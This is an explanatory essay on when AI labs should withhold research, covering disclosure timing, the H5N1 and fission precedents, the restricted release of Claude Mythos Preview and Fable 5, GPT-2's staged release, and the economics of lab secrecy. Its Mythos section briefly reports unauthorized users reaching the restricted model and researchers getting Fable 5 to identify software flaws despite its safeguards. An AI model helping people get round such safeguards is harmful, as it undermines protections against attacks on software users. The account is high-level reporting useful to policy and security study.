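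As a partial remedy, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of some of the withheld documents. A hash is a short code that anyone can compute from a document, but nobody can realistically produce a different document with the same code. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of warning the software's maker. Readers can then compute the hash and confirm that the company had that document in April.

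A hash cannot show what the lab left out of its announcement. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Lie (2026) asked how often the model had reported flaws in sound code, because skilled people still have to sort through a tool's false alarms, which can number in the thousands. Anthropic could answer without endangering anybody, and did so five weeks later. Its *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 reported flaws that the model rated as serious. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. A lab that withholds its methods can usually publish totals and error rates like these from the start.

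Need-to-know rules inside a lab work best when they cover details rather than whole subjects. An engineer on another project does not need to see the code for an attack, but might have a useful opinion on whether the lab should build a model that can write such code. METR found when it studied AI companies that a larger group notices things a small one misses.

### Warning only the people who can fix the flaw

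In the earlier example of a fixable flaw, publishing exposed people to attack for two months, and silence exposed them for an expected four months. Suppose the lab instead tells only the software's maker, who again needs two months to write a patch, and the report has a 5% chance of leaking immediately. The risk of a leak adds 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 months of expected exposure.

Attackers might also find the flaw on their own during those two months. If the 50% chance of secret discovery is spread evenly over the two years, the chance for those two months is about 4%. Attackers would then have the flaw for one month on average, which adds about 0.04 month. The total is 0.14 month, or roughly four days, so a private warning is far better than either publishing or staying silent.

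That advantage depends on the maker fixing the flaw quickly. Suppose nobody sets a deadline and the patch takes a year. The risk of a leak now adds 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 month to the expected time attackers can use the flaw. The chance that attackers find the flaw before the patch rises to 25%. If nobody notices their attacks, they have six months on average to use it, which adds 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 months. The total of 2.1 months is slightly worse than publishing on the first day. This is why security researchers set a publication date when they privately warn a maker.

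Even when a lab sets a date for disclosing flaws, the people it warns may be unable to keep up. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had told the maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. Most of the reports were still within the 90 days that Anthropic then allowed, and a patch took two weeks on average, so the number of patched flaws was bound to rise. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly, and another 827 confirmed flaws were waiting to be reported. A lab in this position may protect more people by paying for help with repairs than by looking for more flaws.

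### Who should decide

The researchers who made a discovery know the most about it, but they also want credit for it and may know little about who would misuse it. Biologists and physicists have both tried to involve other people in deciding what to withhold.

In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use as a model for human flu. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. The groups submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review them. Epstein (2025) explains in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the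 board had no legal power over publication.

In December 2011 all 23 members voted to recommend that the journals cut the details needed to repeat the experiments. They thought the likely benefits, such as better vaccines and monitoring of wild birds, did not justify the risk of misuse, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. They still wanted the details to go to scientists with a legitimate need for them. The journals agreed, but *Science* first wanted a written government plan for sharing them.

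In March 2012 the board reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish a revised version of one paper in full and 12 to 6 to do the same with the other. New information in the revised papers had persuaded members that the research was less dangerous than it first seemed. A meeting at the World Health Organization had also called for full publication. But Ken Berns, a member of the board, gives a more practical reason in *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012). He says there was no good international system for sending the details to the people who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one.

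The board had therefore recommended a measure that nobody could carry out. Before a lab cuts a method out of a paper, it should know who will keep the full version, who may request it and who will answer those requests.

The board also became involved only after both groups had finished their experiments and written their papers, and Holtcamp notes that controlling the spread of a finished manuscript is virtually impossible. Later American rules moved the review to the stage when researchers apply for money. According to Epstein, even the 2024 version covers only government-funded research, so an equivalent rule for AI would miss most of what frontier labs do. A lab can still copy the timing by choosing its reviewers before it runs a dangerous experiment.

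Nuclear physicists first tried to agree on secrecy informally. Leó Szilárd, who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction, saw that it could lead to a weapon and discussed with colleagues whether to keep their results secret. The effort failed because one group, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's in Paris, declined and in 1939 published evidence that splitting uranium releases the extra neutrons a chain reaction needs. In 1940, with Europe at war, American physicists and journal editors set up a more formal arrangement. Authors sent papers on fission to a committee led by the physicist Gregory Breit, which asked them to hold back results of military value.

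The main American journals cooperated with the committee, so it could succeed where private appeals had failed. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American researchers had stopped publishing on fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. An AI lab that suddenly stops publishing on one subject may give its rivals a similar hint.

Neither case supports leaving the decision to the discoverers alone, or to outsiders who don't have to carry it out. For an ordinary software flaw, a standing policy with a deadline is enough. For a dangerous result or a whole model, the group that decides should include the researchers, a security specialist, someone who would use the information for defence, and at least one person with no stake in the lab. A majority vote would avoid the excessive secrecy that comes from giving each member a veto.

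### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic itself decided to restrict Claude Mythos Preview, though it had talked to American officials about the model. According to its announcement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), it did so because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans, and the company did not yet have safeguards that would block the most dangerous uses. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) adds that the company was most worried about the model's skill at turning flaws into complete attacks. In one test, Mythos Preview turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, while Anthropic's previous best model had done so only twice in several hundred attempts.

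Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave model access to eleven named partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. This was a form of structured access, since the partners used the model through Anthropic and cloud providers.

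Some independent observers thought the restriction was reasonable. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that it "sounds necessary" to him.

The phrase comes from the title of Willison's post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* (2026), which he published on the day of the announcement.

Others saw the announcement as marketing. Schneier (2026), in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, called it "very much a PR play" and pointed out that the security company Aisle had found the same flaws with older, cheaper, public models. Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's rival OpenAI, called the announcement "fear-based marketing". A sceptic quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* objected that Anthropic was advertising a powerful model that outsiders could not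 evaluate.

A few outsiders could evaluate Claude Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, reported its tests in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model was the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

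In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* It combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Some earlier comparisons had found little difference between it and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, partly because the testers had used a weaker early version of Mythos Preview.

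Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Publicly recorded serious flaws at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on the search had also risen sharply, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. In curl, which is heavily checked software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype, and that wide access to it would probably force people to patch software much faster.

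The charge of hype is therefore strongest against the headline about thousands of flaws. The better reason for the restriction was the fear of working attacks, which the charge does least to undermine. Good publicity is not evidence against that reason, since a company can profit from a true warning.

A few people in a private online forum got around the restriction and used Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) relays in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed where the model was from leaked information about the company's habits. They reportedly did not use it for attacks, but they still had access two weeks later, when the story came out.

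Such failures become more likely as a programme grows. If each organisation independently has a 1% chance of giving access to someone who should not have it, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%, with 50 organisations, and about 87% with 200. Structured access limits the damage because the lab can revoke an intruder's access once it notices them, which it could not do if the weights were stolen.

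Keeping the group small also has drawbacks. Schneier and Lie argued that 50 companies could not replace the knowledge of specialists in medical devices, industrial controls or regional banking software, and that a private company should not decide alone whose systems get defended first. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months, so any head start for defenders would be short.

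Anthropic wrote in the same post that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which it had "yet to develop". One week later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had changed course, less than three months after judging no existing safeguards sufficient.

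Fable 5 passes requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to a weaker model. Anthropic reserved Mythos 5, a version without the hacking safeguards, for its Glasswing partners. This was narrower than the April restriction, because the public could use the model and lost only some of its answers. According to Anthropic's account of the launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak (one that works across a wide range of tasks), though the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. The tests are evidence in favour of releasing the model, but they don't explain what changed in that final week.

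Three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. It also trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

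The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the Commerce Secretary confirmed the change (Fortune, 2026). Customers had spent more than two weeks without the models and had learned the government's reasons mainly from Anthropic, which disagreed with them. Sharing evidence only with governments leaves the public in this position whenever officials act on it. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards. This may prevent another sudden recall, but it will not by itself give the public more information. In October Anthropic opened three levels of access to applications from security professionals, which partly answers the complaint that it was choosing the defenders itself.

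### A written record of the decision

In its April announcement, Anthropic described the harm it feared and the organisations it gave access to. It named no outside reviewer and made wider release depend on better safeguards without saying how good they had to be. If the company had stated a standard in April, outsiders could have checked the June release against it.

Whenever a lab decides to withhold something, it should keep a short record of the decision, which can be confidential but should be ready to show to a reviewer. The record below is for the fixable flaw in the example.

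| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| The harm feared | Attackers could use the flaw to take over customers' servers during the two months that a patch will take |
| The narrowest measure that meets it | Send the full report to the software's maker. Publish a hash of the report now, and withhold the details from everyone else |
| Who reviewed it | The researcher who found the flaw, the head of security and an outside specialist, who wanted a shorter deadline |
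| When it expires | 30 days after the patch comes out or 90 days after the warning, whichever is sooner. An extension needs a new record with a new reason |

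## A worked case: the staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to release it, because people might use it to flood the internet with fake text. This was an early test in AI of publication restraint, which means delaying, limiting or forgoing publication because of the harm it might do. OpenAI explained its reasons publicly, studied the risks while it waited, and released the full model less than nine months later. Other people built their own copies before then, so there is some evidence of how long the restriction delayed access to such a model.

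GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. When a user typed an opening, the model continued it. Given two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it wrote a news story about a biologist from La Paz exploring the mountains, but it gave the unicorns four horns. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that about half of the samples were reasonable on subjects that were common in the training data, such as Brexit. Results on technical subjects could be poor.

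The announcement listed four misuses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing. OpenAI published a paper, some code for generating text, and a model less than a tenth of the full size. It kept back the larger models, the dataset, and the training code. OpenAI acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce the work and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

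Toby Shevlane, who co-developed the framework for comparing attackers' and defenders' gains, later interviewed people involved in the decision for a doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*. Shevlane quotes a senior member of OpenAI who had generated fake news about Theresa May while sitting in an airport and was startled by how good it was. The same person said withholding the model was partly "a symbolic thing". Staff expected far more capable models within a few years and wanted researchers to get used to holding some of them back. They had also read a January post in which Google researchers listed long, realistic articles among the exciting uses of a similar system, and they wanted to frame the subject before anyone else did.

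### Four models in nine months

| Date in 2019 | Size of the model released | Share of full size | What else OpenAI released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | 8% | A paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Samples of text from all four sizes, and part of the training data |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A report on the risks, and a model contract for sharing models with other organisations |
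| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A detector for GPT-2's text |

OpenAI worked out this schedule as it went along. In February it promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it began using the term "staged release", which MIT Technology Review called a revision of its stance. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it wrote that it had kept to its "original staged release plan", which makes the plan sound older than it was.

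### What OpenAI learned between the stages

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own report, explains that the time between stages was for studying risks and benefits as the models grew. From May, OpenAI also shared the two largest models privately with partners. By August it had four research partners, at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin.

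The Cornell researchers tested whether people believed the model's text. In one group, 72% of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*, according to OpenAI. A person had picked some of the better samples for this test, as a propagandist presumably would. In a later survey, readers rated the text's credibility out of 10, and the average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. Because the full model scored only slightly higher than the 774-million-parameter one, OpenAI became more inclined to release it.

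The scores don't fully support that inference. They measure how convincing one article is, but propagandists can already pay people to write convincing articles. A model would help them mainly by making such text cheap enough to produce in bulk, and a survey of readers can't measure production costs.

Terrorism researchers at Middlebury tried to misuse the model themselves. They showed that it could write propaganda for white supremacists, Marxists, jihadists and anarchists after fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of texts). The Oregon team looked for biases in the model's text, and the Texas team studied whether detectors still worked on fine-tuned versions of the model.

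OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company estimated that everyday use would require 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. To see why, suppose that 1% of a million posts are machine-written and that a detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 human-written ones, so only 16% of the flagged posts would be machine-written. With 99.9% accuracy, that share would rise to 91%.

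OpenAI also watched for misuse. By November it had seen people discuss GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but it had found no code or instructions for using the model that way and no case of anyone doing so. OpenAI added that it could not know about every threat.

It is hard to tell whether any of these findings affected the schedule. In its August post announcing the release of the 774-million-parameter model, OpenAI wrote that the readers' surveys had made it more cautious about releasing models. It added that misuse of that model or a partner's findings could change its plan, but it didn't say what kind of finding would be enough. Middlebury then showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 for propaganda, and OpenAI went ahead with the full release.

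### How much time the restriction bought

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had replicated the full model and would publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a good reason not to. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes about 200 hours of work and 600 to 800 euros in expenses, plus free computing time from Google. He had never worked with this type of model. He told Shevlane that the code OpenAI had released was "basically 80% of what you need", and that the mystery around GPT-2 had made copying it more attractive.

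Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team, called Leahy the day after the announcement and explained the possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had in public. Leahy still leaned towards publishing. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm. But publishing would set an example of ignoring a lab that had asked for caution, the researcher said, and a future model might be dangerous. This persuaded Leahy at once. His model had in any case turned out much weaker than the original.

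Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, had no such conversation before they published a full-size copy of GPT-2 on 22 August. They had emailed the researchers behind GPT-2 with technical questions and received no answer. *OpenGPT-2* put the cost of training at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google had again provided, and stressed that neither student had any experience with language models. On most tests their copy was slightly worse than OpenAI's full model but better than its 774-million-parameter version. In September researchers at the software company Salesforce released a model that was slightly larger than GPT-2 and let users specify the style and subject of the text.

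Shevlane estimates that it took about four to seven months before a malicious user could have downloaded a model similar to the full GPT-2, and calls the staged release a partial success. The Brown students' copy appeared a little over six months after the announcement. A government or large company could have trained its own copy much sooner, so the restriction mainly delayed people who lacked the money or skill to do so. It might have delayed small-time spammers, but probably not the Russian disinformation campaigns that Clark described to Leahy.

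The replications also show that one lab's restraint works only if others hold back too. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and several developers chose to withhold their largest models. But one group publishing its model was enough to undo the restriction, as in the unilateralist's curse. Even a group that withholds its model can help another to publish. The researchers who built Grover, the fake-news generator, withheld their largest model until September but released their training code in May, and the Brown students adapted that code and reused most of its settings.

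### The dispute over whether OpenAI was right

Many researchers thought OpenAI wanted attention. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academics in the field had reacted mostly with hostility, and that some saw no reason for the secrecy except media coverage. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists, who agreed to hold their stories until the 14th. The Next Web accepted that this was normal practice but complained about the alarming headlines that followed.

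Shevlane partly defends OpenAI, arguing that a lab can hardly warn people about a new danger in its own work without seeming to boast, because the power that makes a new capability risky also earns the lab credit. The interviews also suggest that the critics were half right. OpenAI's staff did want attention, but they said they hoped to use it to change how other researchers publish. That is a more respectable motive than selling a product, but an outsider in February 2019 had no way to tell which motive OpenAI had.

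The damage to research was easier to show. VentureBeat noted that other researchers could not fully verify or replicate the results. Zhang (2019), in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, argued that people would believe OpenAI because of its reputation, but that it had earned this reputation by publishing work others could check. He warned that if less honest groups also withheld their work, nobody could catch them. Zhang also complained that OpenAI had shown only its best samples, but added a correction saying that he had looked at the wrong page and that the unselected samples were much closer to the selected ones than he had thought. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) pointed out that OpenAI had published hundreds of unselected samples and stated how many attempts each featured sample took, which few papers did.

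Researchers working on defences also needed the model. Rowan Zellers, the lead researcher on Grover, told Shevlane that withholding such models was the biggest danger, because researchers could not then prepare for stronger ones. OpenAI's results partly support him, since its detectors became more reliable when it trained them on text from larger models. But researchers could do part of this work without the weights, because in May OpenAI published about 250,000 text samples for each model and sampling setting, including the full model, so that others could study how to recognise them.

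The critics also thought that GPT-2 was too weak to justify the fuss. Zhang argued that nobody could directly misuse any of the samples OpenAI had shown. He compared fake text to Photoshop, which he said had done little damage because everyone knows that photographs can be altered. On this view, the best protection against fake text is for the public to know about it. Others pointed out that GPT-2 had improved the record on one standard test of predicting Wikipedia text only from 18.3 to 17.48 (lower is better).

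Zelikman (2019) replied in The Gradient with *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. On another test, of following a long passage, GPT-2 had lowered the record from 99 to 8.6, where lower scores are better and humans score between 1 and 2. Zelikman was also more worried about short comments than long articles, because short comments leave little room for a model to contradict itself. Masses of fake comments sent to an American regulator in support of ending net neutrality had been detected because their wording was nearly identical. GPT-2 could have made each one different.

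Zelikman expected someone to put a copy of GPT-2 online within months anyway. He mainly argued that researchers should use "lower-consequence examples" to work out how to handle dangerous models before they faced harder cases. This argument, which also persuaded Leahy, doesn't depend on GPT-2 being dangerous.

But if a lab rehearses by warning about a weak model and nothing happens, people may take its next warning less seriously. The EFF, an American digital-rights group, raised a related worry in 2019 about hinting at dangers without backing them up. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes an essay in which Clark, who had by then moved to Anthropic, compared the decision to that of a trader who is right about what will happen but wrong about when.

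There is some evidence that the staged release of GPT-2 worked as a rehearsal. Besides Grover's developers, the companies Hugging Face and AI21 Labs limited what they released in 2019, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) still listed staged release as a recommended tactic. The same paper reports that the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer first offered it online, before the planned release of the weights. Releasing models in stages does not help much if the developer can't keep the later stages secret.

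### Four questions about the decision

OpenAI named the misuses it feared but did not explain who would commit them or how GPT-2 would serve those people better than hired writers. The public had to judge the danger from a few samples, while Leahy got a fuller explanation by threatening to publish. That explanation seems to have contained nothing dangerous, so OpenAI could have included it in the February post.

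Withholding the weights was a fairly narrow measure, because OpenAI still published its findings and a small working model. Withholding the dataset is harder to defend, because it consisted of public web pages and anyone with enough patience could collect a similar set, as Leahy and the Brown students did. In 2023 researchers were still downloading the students' version almost 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). Restricting the data therefore did little to stop a determined attacker and hindered many people doing ordinary research.

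OpenAI decided which partners could study the full model, which was a drawback. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board decide this in future releases, so that researchers would have less reason to fear losing access if they published something unflattering.

When OpenAI withheld the full model in February, it set no end date, although it did set a date for reviewing the decision and kept to it. Zhang had suggested a reasonable compromise, which was to commit to releasing the model by a specific day. OpenAI made no such commitment and withheld the full model for two and a half months after the Brown students published theirs. In November it explained that it had waited in order to give other developers an example of a complete staged release. By then the restriction was protecting hardly anybody. Anthropic also set no end date when it restricted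 Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

OpenAI did well at publishing its evidence. It reported that detectors were unreliable and that its partners had made propaganda with the model, but also that it had found no misuse and that several groups had copied its work. The last two findings weakened its own case for secrecy. But most of this evidence came months after the decision to withhold the full model, so critics were right to say in February that OpenAI had not shown the danger.

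Given these answers, a delay of a few months was defensible, since it did outsiders fairly little harm and OpenAI used the time. The February announcement did not justify the delay well, and OpenAI should have ended it in August.

### Why the lack of misuse settles so little

Seeing no misuse of GPT-2 would be only weak evidence that the model was harmless, because a successful restriction on a dangerous model would also have prevented most misuse. Suppose somebody initially thought there was a 50% chance that the full model was dangerous. If restricting a dangerous model had a 90% chance of preventing any visible misuse, and a harmless model was certain to lead to none, then seeing no misuse should lower the 50% only to about 47%.

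The weeks after 22 August are more informative, because anyone could by then download a model about as good as the full GPT-2. OpenAI had found no misuse by 5 November. How much this proves depends on how likely OpenAI was to notice misuse. If it had a 90% chance of spotting misuse of a dangerous model in that time, finding none should lower the probability that the model was dangerous from 50% to 9%. If it had only a 30% chance, the probability should fall to 41%.

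The second case is probably closer to the truth. Eleven weeks is a short time to plan and run a disinformation campaign, and a careful propagandist would not discuss it where OpenAI could see. The other way to catch a campaign was to recognise its generated text, but detectors could not yet do that reliably.

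## Telling secrecy that protects the public from secrecy that protects the company

In February 2019, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI was withholding GPT-2 to protect the public or to attract attention. This is usually the problem when a lab keeps quiet, since outsiders can see that something is missing but not why. The silence is still some evidence of bad results, because a lab has more reason to publish good results than bad ones.

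### What silence reveals

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that silence can reveal bad news. Suppose every lab runs the same safety test, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and customers prefer safer models. If customers assume that a silent lab has an average score of 50, every lab above 50 will publish to avoid being taken for average. The labs that remain silent now average 25, so every lab above 25 publishes too. This continues until only the lab with the worst score gains nothing by publishing, and customers can safely assume that any silent lab has the worst score.

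The argument only works if publishing has no downside for the lab, customers can check what it publishes, and everyone knows that it has a result. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the argument fails when customers can't be sure a company has anything to disclose. Some silent companies don't, and companies with bad enough news can hide among them, as *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains. A lab that never ran a safety test has no result to disclose either, which gives labs a reason not to run one.

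Information hazards also make it harder to tell which silent labs are hiding problems. In an invented example, 20 of 100 labs have a serious problem. Thirty of the 100 stay silent whatever their results because publishing would be dangerous, and problems are as common among them as among the rest. The other 70 publish only if their results are good.

| | Has a problem | Has no problem |
|---|---|---|
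| Genuine reason for silence | 6 labs, silent | 24 labs, silent |
| No such reason | 14 labs, silent | 56 labs, publish |

Of the 44 silent labs, 20 have a problem. Silence should therefore raise an outsider's estimate of the chance that a lab has a problem from 20% to about 45%, but most of the silent labs don't have one.

The result depends heavily on how common genuine reasons for secrecy are. If five labs had one, 83% of the silent labs would have a problem, and if 60 had one, 29% would. A lab that is hiding a problem therefore benefits when people believe that many labs have dangerous research to withhold, even if it has none itself.

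Now suppose an auditor certifies the labs with genuine reasons for secrecy. Outsiders would then know that the 14 silent labs without a certificate all have a problem. If the auditor misjudged one lab in ten of each kind, about 85% of the silent labs without a certificate would have a problem. But six of the 30 labs with genuine reasons have a problem too, so the auditor also has to report on the results, not just the reasons for withholding them.

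Some organisations stay silent about excellent results. *Silence is Safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2018) cites a study in which the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings, while somewhat lower-rated ones disclosed theirs to stand out from the worst. The paper itself is about companies that are unsure what their audience wants. AI labs are often unsure too, because a high score for hacking ability may please an investor and alarm a regulator.

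### Six questions to ask about a lab's secrecy

A lab that withholds information to protect the public can usually say who would misuse it and how. Anthropic's entry in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives the same answer to 27 of 100 questions, that the information is proprietary and that withholding it protects competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google gave more specific reasons for some of its refusals, such as the risk that details of its training data would help people tamper with the data. Outsiders can dispute a reason that specific. A vague answer doesn't prove that a lab is protecting itself, because naming the harm would sometimes give the dangerous idea away. In that case, the lab can still explain its reasons to an auditor.

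**Does the lab also keep the matter from auditors and regulators?** If it does, the danger of public misuse does not explain its secrecy. The lab may still have a good reason to refuse an auditor who also works for a rival or has nowhere secure to keep the documents. Outsiders still have reason to ask questions once officials know. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly favour private disclosure, and argues that this cannot create trust on its own.

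A lab may be protecting itself if it withholds bad news more often than good. Studies of jobs or energy use are useful for checking this because they carry little risk of misuse. Safety failures are less useful because attackers can often exploit them, so a lab may have a good reason to withhold them. Suppose a lab finishes 20 studies of jobs or energy use, half of them favourable, and publishes eight favourable ones and two unfavourable ones. If it had picked ten studies at random, it would have published eight or more favourable ones only about 1% of the time. But the unpublished studies may have been worse research. Outsiders also can't usually count unpublished studies unless the lab announces each one before it knows the result.

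**Does the secrecy expire?** Most software flaws stop being dangerous once they are patched, and most training methods lose their commercial value as rivals catch up. A lab that never sets a date for reviewing such secrets may have another reason for keeping them. But some secrets, such as the recipe for a pathogen, should last.

Labs can relax secrecy about training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, over time. Anthropic scored zero on compute in the 2025 index. In December 2026, its chief science officer disclosed that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Even this rough ceiling is useful to the public, because California requires labs to publish risk summaries at release only for models trained with more than that amount.

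**Do rivals disclose the same thing without harm?** Google withholds its compute figures because, combined with other facts, they could help competitors and attackers work out its methods. IBM publishes its figures, but it estimated that one of its models cost $10 million, and few people would be eager to copy that model. Comparisons between labs of similar strength are more useful. Anthropic and Google both describe how they protect their weights from theft, so another frontier lab would need a good reason to refuse to do the same.

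In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has also begun to publish how it divides its computing power, how much of its AI research AI performs, and how well it oversees its AI agents. Charnock and colleagues feared that publishing how computing power is divided would speed up the race. Now that Anthropic has done so, rivals can less easily cite that risk as a reason for secrecy. But a lack of visible harm is weak evidence that publishing is safe, because nobody would announce that Anthropic's figures had made them hurry.

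**Does the lab's conduct fit its stated reason?** A lab that delays a paper to allow time to fix a flaw should be able to show that somebody is fixing it. A company also looks suspicious when it stops disclosing something that is already public. In its 2024 answers for the index, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power, but it did not answer the same question in 2025. This might be a false alarm, since a supplier's name can become sensitive during negotiations.

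None of these questions is conclusive on its own. Suppose that 80% of silent labs with a problem would refuse an auditor, as would 20% of silent labs without a problem. In the example of 100 labs, a refusal would raise the chance of a problem from 45% to 77%, and letting the auditor in would lower it from 45% to 17%. A second bad sign that was equally strong and independent of the first would raise the chance from 77% to 93%. Bad signs often won't be independent, though, because one cautious legal department could be responsible for a vague reason, a missing end date and a refusal to admit auditors.

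### Comparing labs

The Foundation Model Transparency Index makes it easier to compare how secretive labs are. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT judged one leading model from each company on 100 yes-or-no questions. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, 30 the model itself, and 36 its use and effects. Seven companies wrote their own reports in 2025, and the researchers searched public documents for the other six. Two people scored every answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then correct or add to their answers, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

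The table gives each company's total and the share of points it earned on three subjects.

| Company and model | Total out of 100 | Compute | Capabilities | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 95 | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 72 | 100% | 50% | 40% |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 66 | 22% | 75% | 60% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 46 | 0% | 25% | 60% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 11% | 25% | 20% |
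| Amazon, Nova Premier | 39 | 11% | 50% | 40% |
| OpenAI, o3 | 35 | 0% | 25% | 60% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 32 | 44% | 50% | 20% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 31 | 22% | 50% | 20% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 26 | 11% | 50% | 0% |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | 18 | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Midjourney, V7 | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 14 | 11% | 25% | 0% |

Twelve of the 13 companies published test results on what their models could do. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. The index suggests this is because capability results help sell a model, while risk results may invite lawsuits.

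That looks like a habit of withholding bad news, but not at every company. Anthropic and OpenAI scored much higher on risks than on capabilities, partly because two of the four capability questions cover testing code and any overlap between training and test data, which almost no company discloses. Alibaba and xAI fit that description better, since they published some capability results and scored zero on risks.

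The index's total scores are less informative than the answers to particular questions. A figure for water use adds as much to the total as a risk assessment done before release. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, partly because they could supply facts that nobody else could find. The index also measures what the public can read, so a lab gets little credit for showing its results to an auditor in private.

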